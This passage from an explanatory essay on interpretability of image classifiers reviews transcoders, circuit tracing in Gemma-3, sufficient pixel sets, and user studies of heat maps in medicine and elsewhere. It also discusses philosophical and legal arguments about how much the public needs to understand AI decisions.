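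Replacing the late blocks barely affects accuracy. Replacing every block in the network lets small errors from the early layers build up, and accuracy falls by 9 to 12 points with large patches, but by only 1.2 points with small patches and the better variant. Replacing the blocks only for the class token, the vector CLIP uses to produce its answer, left accuracy practically unchanged in all four cases.

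However, the copy can be as accurate as the original and still classify some images differently, so anyone who uses it to explain a particular "cat" decision has to check that it also classifies that image as "cat", and by a similar margin.

The copies also give limited information about what the features mean. Chatzoudis and colleagues use them to divide credit among layers. A layer's share is (c · ŷ) / (ŷ · ŷ), where c is the layer's contribution and ŷ is the total output. If two layers contribute (3, 1) and (1, 2), the total is (4, 3), and their shares are 15/25 = 0.6 and 10/25 = 0.4. For the patches, most of the credit for a block's output went to features from the same layer, while for the class token it was spread over many layers.

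To test these shares, the researchers ranked the layers separately for each picture and removed contributions from the imitation of the last block. Without the top-ranked layer, accuracy on the network with large patches fell from 80.54 to 74.94 per cent. With only the top four layers, it was 80.56 per cent. The shares therefore identify which contributions matter for a single picture. But a person cannot weigh "layer 4 supplied a third of the final block's output" as a reason for the decision. The researchers plan to name the features in future work, and also to address the attention between patches, which the transcoders leave unchanged.

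### Tracing one answer about one picture

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to explaining a single decision with named parts. It studies Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google that takes pictures and text. In one example, the model receives a photograph of a sea otter and the beginning of a sentence, "This is the image of a", and continues with the animal's name. An image encoder first turns the photograph into 256 vectors, which a 34-layer language model then processes together with the words.

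Yang and colleagues trained a transcoder for each of the 34 MLP blocks. For a given picture and sentence, they freeze the attention weights and the other non-linear steps at the values they have for that input. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, and each contribution is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a connection strength. These contributions form a graph that leads from the picture and the words to the answer.

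Whatever a transcoder fails to reproduce goes into the graph as an error node. Suppose a feature for "cat" receives 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 from a fur feature, 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 from a whisker feature and 0.3 from an error node. The total of 2.0 is exact, but the 15 per cent from the error node is unexplained. To keep the graph manageable, the researchers also stop adding features once those included account for 80 per cent of the total influence, which usually leaves fewer than 2,000 features.

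Human experts then have to interpret the graph. They look at the pictures and texts that activate each feature most strongly, decide what the feature represents, and merge features with similar roles until a simple diagram remains. One graph takes 20 minutes to compute on a powerful graphics processor, but collecting the examples for about 1,000 features takes another 20 hours of processor time. Training the transcoders took eight such processors about 60 hours.

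The diagrams passed some intervention tests. For a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet", Yang and colleagues suppressed the features for Mars and activated features they had found using a picture of Earth. Later features and the final answer changed to Earth. The researchers also offer an explanation for a familiar mistake, counting five fingers on a hand that has six. In their account, features for "hand" strongly activate those for "five", which outweigh the visual features for "six". A heat map would have highlighted the hand without showing this interaction. The evidence is a set of examples, though. They judged the effects by inspection, on the version of the model with transcoders in place, and say that a quantitative evaluation is difficult because it takes so much human work.

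The largest gap is at the beginning, because the graph starts from the 256 vectors, after the image encoder has done most of the visual processing. For that stage the researchers have only attention maps, which they admit sometimes fail to mark the relevant area. So the graph may show that a fur feature led to "sea otter", but not how the pixels activated the fur feature. Freezing the attention weights leaves a second gap, because the graph then can't explain why the model attended to one patch and not another. Yang and colleagues add that they often found many near-identical visual features active at once, and that it was hard to tell features that carry out a calculation from those that hold its result.

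### Pixels that settle the label

Some researchers have looked for a mathematical guarantee about the pixels instead of retracing the classifier's intermediate steps. A set of pixels is sufficient if keeping them fixed guarantees the same label, however the other pixels change. The smallest such set would give a compact and fully reliable account of which pixels settled the label.

The definition separates the two toy cat detectors, which Shapley values could not do. Either whiskers or ears alone are sufficient for model A, but only the two together are sufficient for model B.

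It also gives a surprising answer for the four-pixel classifier, whose picture has the values 56, 231, 24 and 2 and the label "dog". "Ship" can never beat "dog", whatever the pixels are, so only "cat" could replace it. If the last pixel stays at 2 and the other three turn black, "cat" wins by 1.9 points, so the last pixel alone is not sufficient. It is sufficient together with any one of the others. Without it, no two pixels are sufficient, because "cat" gains 2 points for each step the last pixel brightens. This dark pixel belongs to every smallest sufficient set, although it contributed nothing to the score for "dog". The three such sets are equally valid, so even this strict definition doesn't produce a single explanation.

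These sets are easy to find in a linear classifier because each pixel has its own worst value, regardless of the others. In a deep network, the worst value of one pixel depends on the rest, and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ possible sets, a number with more than 15,000 digits. A program need not try them all, but Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, proved that no clever shortcut is likely to work in every case. They studied classifiers with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, which neural networks can reproduce, and relaxed the requirement. A set S counts as relevant if the label survives with at least a chosen probability δ when the other inputs are random:

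P(f(y) = f(x) | y agrees with x on S) ≥ δ

Deciding whether a relevant set of a given size exists is complete for the complexity class NP^PP. Roughly, even a computer that could always guess the right set would still have to confirm the guess by working out what share of all possible completions keep the label, which is a very hard counting problem.

Approximate answers do not help much. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient method can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of inputs and α is any number above zero. With 50,176 inputs and α = 0.1, that factor is about 17,000. Returning the whole picture is hardly worse, since it guarantees a factor of 50,176. The theorem concerns the worst case, so the problem may be easier for a particular trained network.

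Researchers have made progress on an easier problem, which is to find a set from which no pixel can be dropped, even if it isn't the smallest set. A program starts with all the pixels fixed, releases them one at a time, and fixes a pixel again if releasing it would allow the label to change. This needs only one check per pixel, but the result depends on the order in which the pixels are released. If the program releases the dark pixel of the four-pixel picture first, it ends up with the other three. None of those three can be dropped, even though a different set of only two pixels would also guarantee the label.

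Each check is still hard for a deep network, so Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, also limited how far the released pixels may change. Their program passes each check to a verifier, software that either proves that no allowed change alters the label or finds one that does. They obtained guaranteed explanations for small pictures of handwritten digits, road signs and runways. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, also worked with small pictures. They sped up the checks by first running them on a simplified network, built so that any set of pixels sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original.

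For large photographs, the strict definition has a further problem that faster computers would not solve. A sufficient set must guarantee "cat" whatever the rest of the picture shows, including the invisible noise of adversarial examples. If noise in one corner can turn "cat" into "dog", every sufficient set must include that corner, and the smallest set may cover most of the picture. Limiting how far the pixels may change keeps the sets small, but a guarantee that holds when each background pixel changes by a few steps of brightness does not cover replacing the sofa with a carpet.

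## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

An explanation can help people even if it leaves out most of the model's computation, but not if they can't understand it, however faithful it is. Researchers test how much explanations help by giving them to people and measuring how well those people judge a model's answers, predict them, or notice a flaw in what the model has learned. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments, reports that the effects vary in size and even direction with the task, the kind of explanation and the design of the study.

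### Doctors reading scans

Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations of AI systems for medical images. Heat maps and other attribution methods featured in 37 of them. The studies differed too much to combine in a meta-analysis, so the review counts how many of those that measured an outcome directly found a benefit:

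| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Studies that found a benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding of the explanation | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 |
| Protection against the AI's mistakes | 6 | 2 |

Clinicians mostly liked the explanations and said they understood them, but such ratings are weak evidence. In one of the studies, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the AI's output. About two-thirds of the studies had ten or fewer participants.

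The count for diagnostic decisions also overstates how often explanations help. It includes an experiment by Jin and colleagues (2024) in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time on their own, 87.7 per cent with the AI's answer, and 88.5 per cent with the answer and a SmoothGrad heat map. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, so nearly all of the benefit came from the answer. When the heat maps led the surgeons to change their decisions, 31 per cent of the changes were wrong.

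A study can overstate the value of an explanation if it compares doctors who have both the AI and the explanation with doctors who have neither. The order of the readings can also mislead. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists improved from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent on 912 images when they had Grad-CAM maps, and read about 25 per cent faster. But they read each scan without the map first, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the scan a second time.

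Other careful studies in the review found no benefit, or even harm. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of an AI system for breast cancer. More detail made the output harder to understand and lowered diagnostic accuracy compared with the simplest version. Carlile and colleagues (2020) gave 45 emergency physicians an AI reading with a Grad-CAM map as they checked chest X-rays for COVID-19 in their routine work. The physicians did not change their diagnoses. A three-centre trial on narrowed neck arteries did find a significant improvement, so the result may depend on the specialty and the design of the explanation.

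Many developers never test whether explanations help users. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of AI for scans made where the patient is treated. Only two gave clinical users any explanation, and none tested whether the users understood it or changed a decision because of it.

### Accepting answers that are wrong

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes appropriate reliance on an AI system as following its right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. People over-rely on the system when they follow wrong answers, and under-rely on it when they reject right ones. A questionnaire about trust can't measure appropriate reliance, because more trust is good only if the system is trustworthy.

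Researchers instead include cases that the AI gets wrong and record how often people accept its answer. They have to count these cases separately from the ones it gets right. Suppose a classifier labels 100 photographs, 80 of them correctly, and people decide whether to accept each label.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right labels accepted | 72 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
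| Wrong labels accepted | 10 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 82 of 100 | 84 of 100 |

Explanations raise the number of correct decisions here, but over-reliance also rises from 50 to 70 per cent. This would look like a success in a study that reported only the bottom row. If the wrong labels are the dangerous ones, such as missed tumours, the explanations have done harm.

DARPA's managers reported that explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong. The medical studies offer little support for this. Only six of the 51 in Ud Din and colleagues' review directly tested whether explanations protected against mistakes, and two of those found that explanations made matters worse. In one of the two, by Bergomi and colleagues (2025), ten clinicians followed the AI 86 per cent of the time, although the researchers had deliberately included cases it got wrong.

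The review also describes a larger experiment but did not count it because the researchers had drawn the explanations by hand. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 decisions about mammograms from 92 radiologists. Heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without added numerical details. Because no attribution method had produced these maps, it is not obvious that a more faithful method would have helped. One possible reason the heat maps did not help comes from an eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues (2024), which found that physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

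### Judging a label

Experiments with everyday photographs allow larger samples. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people without special training whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heat map, and others saw the three training pictures of the predicted class that the network treated as most similar.

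One heat map, the control, came from a separate program that marks the most noticeable object in any picture and uses no information about the classifier. Two-thirds of the test photographs had wrong labels, half of those because the researchers had added adversarial noise. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
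| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation, a masking method | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Control map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people did best when shown similar pictures, and the differences between the heat maps were not significant. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either similar pictures or Extremal Perturbation than with no explanation.

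Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for a realistic mix of photographs without adversarial noise. On ImageNet, a computer that accepted every label above a certain confidence made the right decision 80.8 per cent of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence reached 84.8 per cent, and people with heat maps reached up to 88.8. People with the control map also beat the computer by at least about six points, so much of the benefit may come from pointing at the object, which requires no knowledge of how the classifier works. On pictures of dogs, people with heat maps did worse than the computer's 81.1 per cent, while people shown similar pictures reached 82.9.

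Similar training pictures help when the user can see how they differ from the photograph. In one example, the classifier labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", and the training pictures showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked. With the noisy dog photographs, the similar pictures often showed a breed almost identical to the right one, and most people cannot tell a mountain dog from a Gordon setter. A heat map often covers the main object whether the label is right or wrong.

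*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared heat maps with classifiers designed to be interpretable. The researchers tested 950 people online, 50 in each of 19 studies. In one task, participants saw a bird photograph with an explanation of the classifier's answer and decided whether the answer was right. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to use the explanation. ProtoTree, one of the four methods, combines a tree of yes-or-no decisions with ProtoPNet's comparisons to training pictures.

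| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

With every method, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Grad-CAM hardly helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, while ProtoPNet and BagNet helped somewhat more. Kim, Meister and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong answers. Their data don't establish this, because no group judged the answers without explanations, and people might have accepted just as many wrong answers that way.

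*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study treats prototype models unfairly because it hid the similarity scores these models use, grouped the prototypes by class, and asked people for finely graded ratings of vague qualities. The study's researchers had simplified the explanations because participants in trial runs found the full versions overwhelming. For example, participants made only the last two decisions in ProtoTree's tree, which has 511 decision points. The results therefore apply to simplified explanations, though the same people would probably have found the full ones harder to use.

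Participants still valued explanations. They wanted a classifier without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones, before they would switch to it. After learning how they had done on the task, they rated their understanding of the method lower than before.

### Predicting what the model will answer

Kate Saenko judged an explanation by whether people can predict what the network will do next. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) calls this task forward simulation. It is a better test of understanding than judging whether a label is right, because people who know about birds can spot a wrong label without knowing anything about the network.

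BagNet is an example of how a faithful explanation can fail to help people. It is designed to choose the label whose heat map contains the most evidence. Kim, Meister and colleagues showed participants the maps for four labels and asked which label the classifier had chosen, so participants only had to find the reddest map. They were correct 50.4 per cent of the time when the classifier was right and 30.0 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The maps for the leading labels looked too similar for people to compare by eye.

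Grad-CAM did better, with 69.2 and 53.6 per cent. But people using the same maps to identify the species were right only 26.4 per cent of the time on photographs the classifier had got wrong. They could learn something from the maps about which species the network had chosen, but almost nothing about which species the bird was. The maps could therefore help a developer study the network's mistakes, but would not help a birdwatcher correct them.

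In these tests the explanation stays on the screen, so people can use it without learning anything general about the classifier. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) designed a harder test, which Kim, Meister and colleagues describe. Participants first study a classifier's labels for example pictures, along with explanations. Then they predict its labels for new pictures without seeing explanations. To do well, they need to have learned a pattern that carries over, such as the classifier labeling pictures "wolf" when there is snow.

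Colin and colleagues also found that automatic scores for heat maps poorly predict how well people do with them, and the other two studies had similar results. Nguyen and colleagues compared people's accuracy with three scores that measure how well a map covers the object, and found correlations ranging from −0.12 to 0.22. A developer who chooses the heat-map method with the best score therefore has little reason to expect it to help users most.

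### Finding a bad habit

A classifier can score well on its test pictures by relying on a clue that won't be there in practice. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that people around 1900 believed could count. The best-known successes of explanations are in finding such clues.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to recognise snow. They showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who all had some training in machine learning. The only two wrong answers were a husky in snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". The students then saw the same pictures again with LIME explanations.

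| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No group saw the pictures twice without explanations, so part of the change may have come from a second look. The examples also made the flaw unusually easy to find, and 12 students had already suspected it. Even so, the change was large, and it involved both what the students knew about the classifier and how much they trusted it.

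In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a flaw that nobody had planted. They used layer-wise relevance propagation to make heat maps for a classifier trained on a standard collection of photographs. For some horse pictures, the map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a photographer's tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the collection's organisers and users had overlooked the tags for years.

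Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures to check the result. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the classifier's confidence that the picture showed a horse, and pasting one onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classification from "car" to "horse". A neural network trained for the same task relied on the horse and rider instead, and removing the tag hardly affected it.

But that neural network had a flaw of its own. It recognised some aeroplanes partly from the strips added at the edges to make the pictures square. The researchers missed this when they looked through its heat maps for all 20 classes, because nobody had thought to look at the edges. A program that sorted the heat maps into groups of similar ones revealed the pattern.

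*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found a similar problem where the stakes were higher. The researchers copied the methods of published systems for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Their 408 X-rays of infected patients came from scientific papers and websites, while the other 112,120 came from a single US hospital. A network could therefore do well just by recognising where an X-ray came from. When tested on X-rays from other hospitals, the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

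Heat maps showed some of the reasons. They often highlighted the lungs, but also arrows, the edges of the picture, and the markers for the patient's left or right side, which looked different in the two sources. Swapping the markers between pictures changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches of the same size. DeGrave and colleagues add that some shortcuts, such as how the patient is positioned, also work at other hospitals. Testing a system elsewhere can miss these shortcuts, so it is worth using explanations as well.

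### When nobody suspects the flaw

In these cases the flaw was visible, and specialists were looking for one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when users don't know what to look for. They trained networks to depend on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm the dependence, they added the mark to pictures that lacked it and checked that the network's label changed more than 85 per cent of the time.

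Heat maps highlighted the tag when the pictures contained it. Maps of pictures without the tag can't show it, and the same is true of the hidden trigger in Turek's poisoned classifier. All the methods also had trouble with the blurred background, which has no distinct shape.

The maps also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marks only the tag, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. For dog photographs, the plain gradient scored 0.71 on a network that depended on the tag and 0.76 on one that ignored it. Integrated Gradients scored 0.79 and 0.77 on the same two networks. Finding out whether a network depends on a highlighted tag therefore still requires a test like the one with the Ferrari.

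They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some of the 200 learned in advance that the classifier might depend on irrelevant marks. The table gives the median answers for classifiers that did depend on such marks.

| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
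| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

Every kind of explanation lowered the median rating by at least a point, so "ineffective" is slightly too harsh a summary of these figures. But people without a warning still gave the flawed classifier a 3, the middle of the scale, so they became less sure about it without rejecting it. Those who saw influential training pictures also gave a sound classifier a 3, which suggests that the pictures made them more doubtful in general. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the flawed classifier.

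### Who gained, and from what

Heat maps have helped machine-learning specialists more than anyone else, when used to find visible flaws. The specialists could inspect many pictures, edit them and run the model again. Even specialists may judge single answers better with examples than with heat maps. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their experiment with 11 researchers, and the six who saw similar training pictures were right 76.7 per cent of the time, compared with 68.0 per cent for the five who saw Grad-CAM maps. Eleven people are too few to settle the matter, though the difference matches the larger experiment on ImageNet.

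Ud Din and colleagues report that examples and medical concepts helped doctors more consistently than heat maps did, but the studies behind this are small. Cabitza and colleagues (2024) showed 16 readers similar past cases instead of heat maps, and accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent, with specialists benefiting most. In a later study with ten participants, the same group presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved accuracy and brought trust closer to the system's actual reliability. Ten radiologists reading prostate scans rated heat maps poorly because the maps marked the wrong places. In another study, seven radiologists scored prostate scans more accurately with explanations based on concepts. Examples and opposing evidence may help because they require doctors to compare alternatives.

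People without special training benefited from seeing similar pictures when they judged labels for familiar things. The choice of pictures also matters. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compared an ordinary search for similar examples with one guided by the features of the case. The guided search made people slightly better at spotting the model's mistakes. It lowered their average rating of how correct the wrong answers were from 2.83 to 2.49, and left their rating of right answers almost unchanged, at 4.33 instead of 4.35.

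## How much of this does the public need to understand?

Seeing a few similar training pictures can help people judge a classifier's label, although the pictures leave out almost all of the computation. Several philosophers, doctors and engineers argue that the public never needs an account of that computation, even for decisions that matter far more than labelling a cat.

### The argument in steps

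1. The public has to be able to use AI systems sensibly, contest decisions that are wrong, and govern what organisations do with these systems.
2. People can do all of this without following the computation behind each answer.
3. So public understanding does not have to reach full retracing.

Few people would dispute the list of tasks, so the argument is about what those tasks require. A list of multiplications would not help in any of these three cases. Someone who searches holiday photographs for cats needs to know that the search misses some in poor light. A woman whose bank refuses her a loan needs to find out whether it used the correct income. A parliament debating face recognition needs to know how often the software picks the wrong person, and whether it does so more often for some groups.

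They all still need true information, and somebody has to be able to check it. The argument limits only what the public must understand. Other people may still need to understand more, and an explanation that satisfies people may still be inadequate.

*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski's argument that the right an explanation serves should determine what it contains. For example, people with a right to correct errors need to see the errors, and people with a right against discrimination need to see which factors affected the decision.

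### People explain themselves without knowing their neurons

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, invent a bank customer named Lucie. A neural network gives her a credit score of 550, and the bank rejects her mortgage application. The bank's staff show her a diagram of ten layers with 128 units each, describe how the network learned from millions of old cases, and let her watch the numbers for her case pass from layer to layer until 550 comes out. She still doesn't know whether the problem was her income, some late card payments or the people she follows on Twitter.

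Cappelen and Dever think Lucie is entitled to a justifying reason and should not have to work through the network's calculations to get one. They compare the network with people, who have always explained their decisions without knowing how their own brains are wired, so explaining a decision doesn't require that knowledge. They also find it tempting to call such knowledge irrelevant, but that is a much bigger claim. People can walk without knowing any anatomy, but a surgeon needs it to repair a knee. Similarly, tracing the dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 let researchers say which animals the network would misclassify if they removed one unit.

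The word "reason" is also ambiguous, as Cappelen and Dever mention in a footnote. It can mean something that counts in favour of a decision or what actually brought the decision about. In their example, lower child obesity is a good reason to tax sugary drinks, but a government might introduce the tax because many legislators own shares in bottled water companies. A bank could give Lucie a good reason for refusing the loan, such as her low income, when the network had responded to her Twitter account. To contest the decision, she needs to know what the network responded to.

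### Is it unfair to ask more of machines?

People are not reliable guides to their own reasons either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour as an outside observer would, using common-sense theories about what usually causes it.

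In *Do We Really Want Explainable AI?*, a talk to fellow computer scientists, Edward Lee of Berkeley gives a more serious example. He cites a study of Israeli judges who refused parole more often the longer it had been since their last meal break. Any of those judges could have given a respectable reason for each refusal, and none of the reasons would have been about food. This example is weaker than Lee suggests. Other researchers replied that the order of the cases was not random, because prisoners without a lawyer tended to come up just before a break. The stocking experiment is better evidence because the experimenters controlled the order.

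Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, see a double standard in how much explanation is demanded of machines and of people. Courts and employers let people explain their decisions by what they believed and wanted, and do not ask how their brains produced them. Zerilli and colleagues think roughly this kind of explanation should be enough for machines too, and that demanding more is unrealistic.

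Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) reply in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* that a double standard is justified in some situations, and they apply this to automated transport. Several differences between people and image classifiers support their position. When someone says they recognised a cat by its whiskers, listeners can assume the speaker means roughly what they would mean, because people have similar eyes and learn words in similar ways. They can't assume that a classifier uses concepts the way they do. Cappelen and Dever themselves argue that a network trained to detect stop signs may respond to an obscure property that most stop signs in its training pictures happened to share. Adversarial examples are evidence that this happens.

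A classifier with a blind spot also repeats its mistake in every hospital that uses it, whereas a radiologist with the same blind spot misreads only her own patients' scans. Classifiers are easier to check than people, too, because an examiner can give a classifier the same photograph a thousand times with one detail changed, while a judge who hears a case again will remember it. The unreliability of human explanations is therefore a poor reason to accept unreliable ones from machines when a better check is available.

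These differences justify stricter requirements for machines, but mostly requirements for testing. They do not show that Lucie herself would benefit from following the computation.

### Medicines whose workings nobody knew

London (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century and still aren't sure why it helps. In his view, doctors should judge a diagnostic system as they judge a drug, by careful evidence that it works for a particular purpose. He adds that a persuasive theory of why a treatment should work can make it harder to discover whether it does.

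The comparison is useful but limited. It counts against the idea that opacity alone makes a system unacceptable. But doctors who prescribe lithium also test the patient's blood regularly, because the dose that helps is close to the dose that harms. A drug also stays chemically the same between hospitals, while the pictures a classifier receives change with the camera, the staff and the patients. DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 networks, for example, did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

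A drug also doesn't make decisions about people. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases that right on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. People spend much of their lives under institutions they cannot easily leave, such as employers, schools and courts. To look after their own interests, they need to know the rules well enough to plan for a good decision and to challenge a bad one. A trial showing that a hiring program picks good workers on average does not help an applicant whom the program confused with someone else.

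Vredenburgh shows that some people need more than evidence of accuracy. An applicant needs to know the rule that the institution applied and the facts it applied the rule to, but does not need a full retracing of the decision. When a neural network makes the decision, the institution has no such rule to state. It can instead offer an approximation, test what would have changed the result, or use a model whose rule people can read, which Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions.

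### Simplifications, and who chooses them

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) argues that simplified explanations of AI models can work like approximations in science, leaving out or distorting many details so that people can grasp the pattern that made the difference. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. This is false, but the law still explains why a sealed bottle bulges in the sun. Fleisher's argument directly answers Rudin's objection that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because the gas law is wrong somewhere too, yet it improves physicists' understanding of gases.

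Physicists also know where the gas law fails, for example when a gas is close to turning into a liquid. A user looking at a heat map or a list of highlighted patches seldom knows where the explanation fails. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users how well LIME's weighted sum fits the classifier, which would give them some of this information.

Unlike a physicist describing a gas, a company may also have good reasons to hide part of what its model does. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, warn that one decision usually has several technically correct explanations, and that the organisation explaining it chooses which to give. In one of their examples, a bank tells a rejected applicant that it would have approved her with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a loan $100,000 smaller. It does not tell her that it would also have approved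 her if she were a man. In another, the maker of a self-driving car blames an accident on bad roads and human error, and leaves out the car's slow brakes.

These examples are invented, and Martens and colleagues do not measure how often companies behave this way. But such explanations make it possible, because several changes can flip the same label, as they did for the four-pixel classifier, and the calculation does not identify which one the affected person most needs to know. Fleisher's defence therefore works best when the person who chooses the simplification wants the listener to understand, or when someone else can check what it leaves out.

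Martens and colleagues also point out that "why did the system refuse me credit?" differs from "why am I a bad risk?". A simplified account of the model explains only the refusal, because a model can predict well from facts that don't cause the outcome it predicts. An applicant who confuses the two questions may spend a year changing something that makes no difference to her finances.

### Testing instead of explaining

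*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues against trying to explain single decisions to doctors and patients with the methods available then. A heat map leaves the viewer to guess what in the highlighted area mattered, and people tend to guess whatever they would have looked for themselves. The paper recommends thorough testing instead, including at hospitals that did not supply the training data, and advises against requiring explainability before a system can be used.

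The user studies mostly support them. Heat maps added little to surgeons' accuracy, and few studies tested for protection against the AI's mistakes, most of which found none. For a doctor deciding how much to rely on a classifier, its error rate on similar patients is probably more useful than a heat map.

Testing also has limits. If a good test has shown that a classifier is right 96 per cent of the time, people can expect about 400 wrong decisions in 10,000. But the test doesn't show which ones are wrong, and anyone affected by a decision will want to know whether theirs is. A test also covers only the pictures in it, so it can miss a planted trigger or a shortcut that happens to work at the test hospitals too.

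Specialists found flaws of this kind by following up explanations with experiments, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they pasted a photographer's tag onto a picture of a Ferrari. So testing is the better protection for most patients, but the people who design the tests still need to look inside the model to find what is worth testing.

### Rules that reward a convincing story

Lee worries about what happens when lawmakers demand explanations without saying what would count as one. He reports that policy makers tend to assume that at least the programmer must know why a network gave its answer, but he has written such programs and has "no clue". If a law requires transparency about the algorithm, he expects banks to offer rejected customers a file of several gigabytes containing every arithmetic operation. Such a file, like the log of ResNet-50's steps for a single photograph, would help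 nobody.

A law that insists on a readable explanation could do more damage. Lee describes how a company might comply:

1. Train one network to write an explanation from the facts of a case and the decision, in no more than a dozen steps.
2. Train a second network to tell these explanations from ones written by people.
3. Train the two against each other until the second can no longer tell the difference.

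The result would be a machine that can convincingly justify any decision or its opposite. Its explanations would contain no information about how the original system reached its answer, just as the program that gave human-sounding reasons for moves in Frogger had no information about why the player had moved. Lee expects that people would then find it very hard to overturn a machine's decision, although the law was supposed to make that easier.

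Lee also considers a milder use, in which the machine argues for both conviction and acquittal and a person decides between them. In a small medical study, arguments for and against a diagnosis improved accuracy. He still thinks this is risky in court, because the person might judge which argument is better instead of deciding the case.

His prediction depends on the law rewarding explanations for being convincing. A law could instead require statements that can be tested by changing the input and running the system again. A company could meet that requirement with "With no unpaid phone bill, you would have been accepted", but not with "You were refused because you seemed unreliable". If it invented a testable statement, it would risk somebody checking it.

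### Who has to understand more

If the public can manage with short, checkable statements, other people have to check them. Martens and colleagues describe how much these groups' needs differ. The table applies the idea to an image classifier.

| Who | What they have to do | What they need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone who uses the label | Decide when to rely on it | Error rates for similar pictures, and known failures |
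| Someone the decision affects | Notice a mistake and contest it | The data used, what counted, and what would have changed the result |
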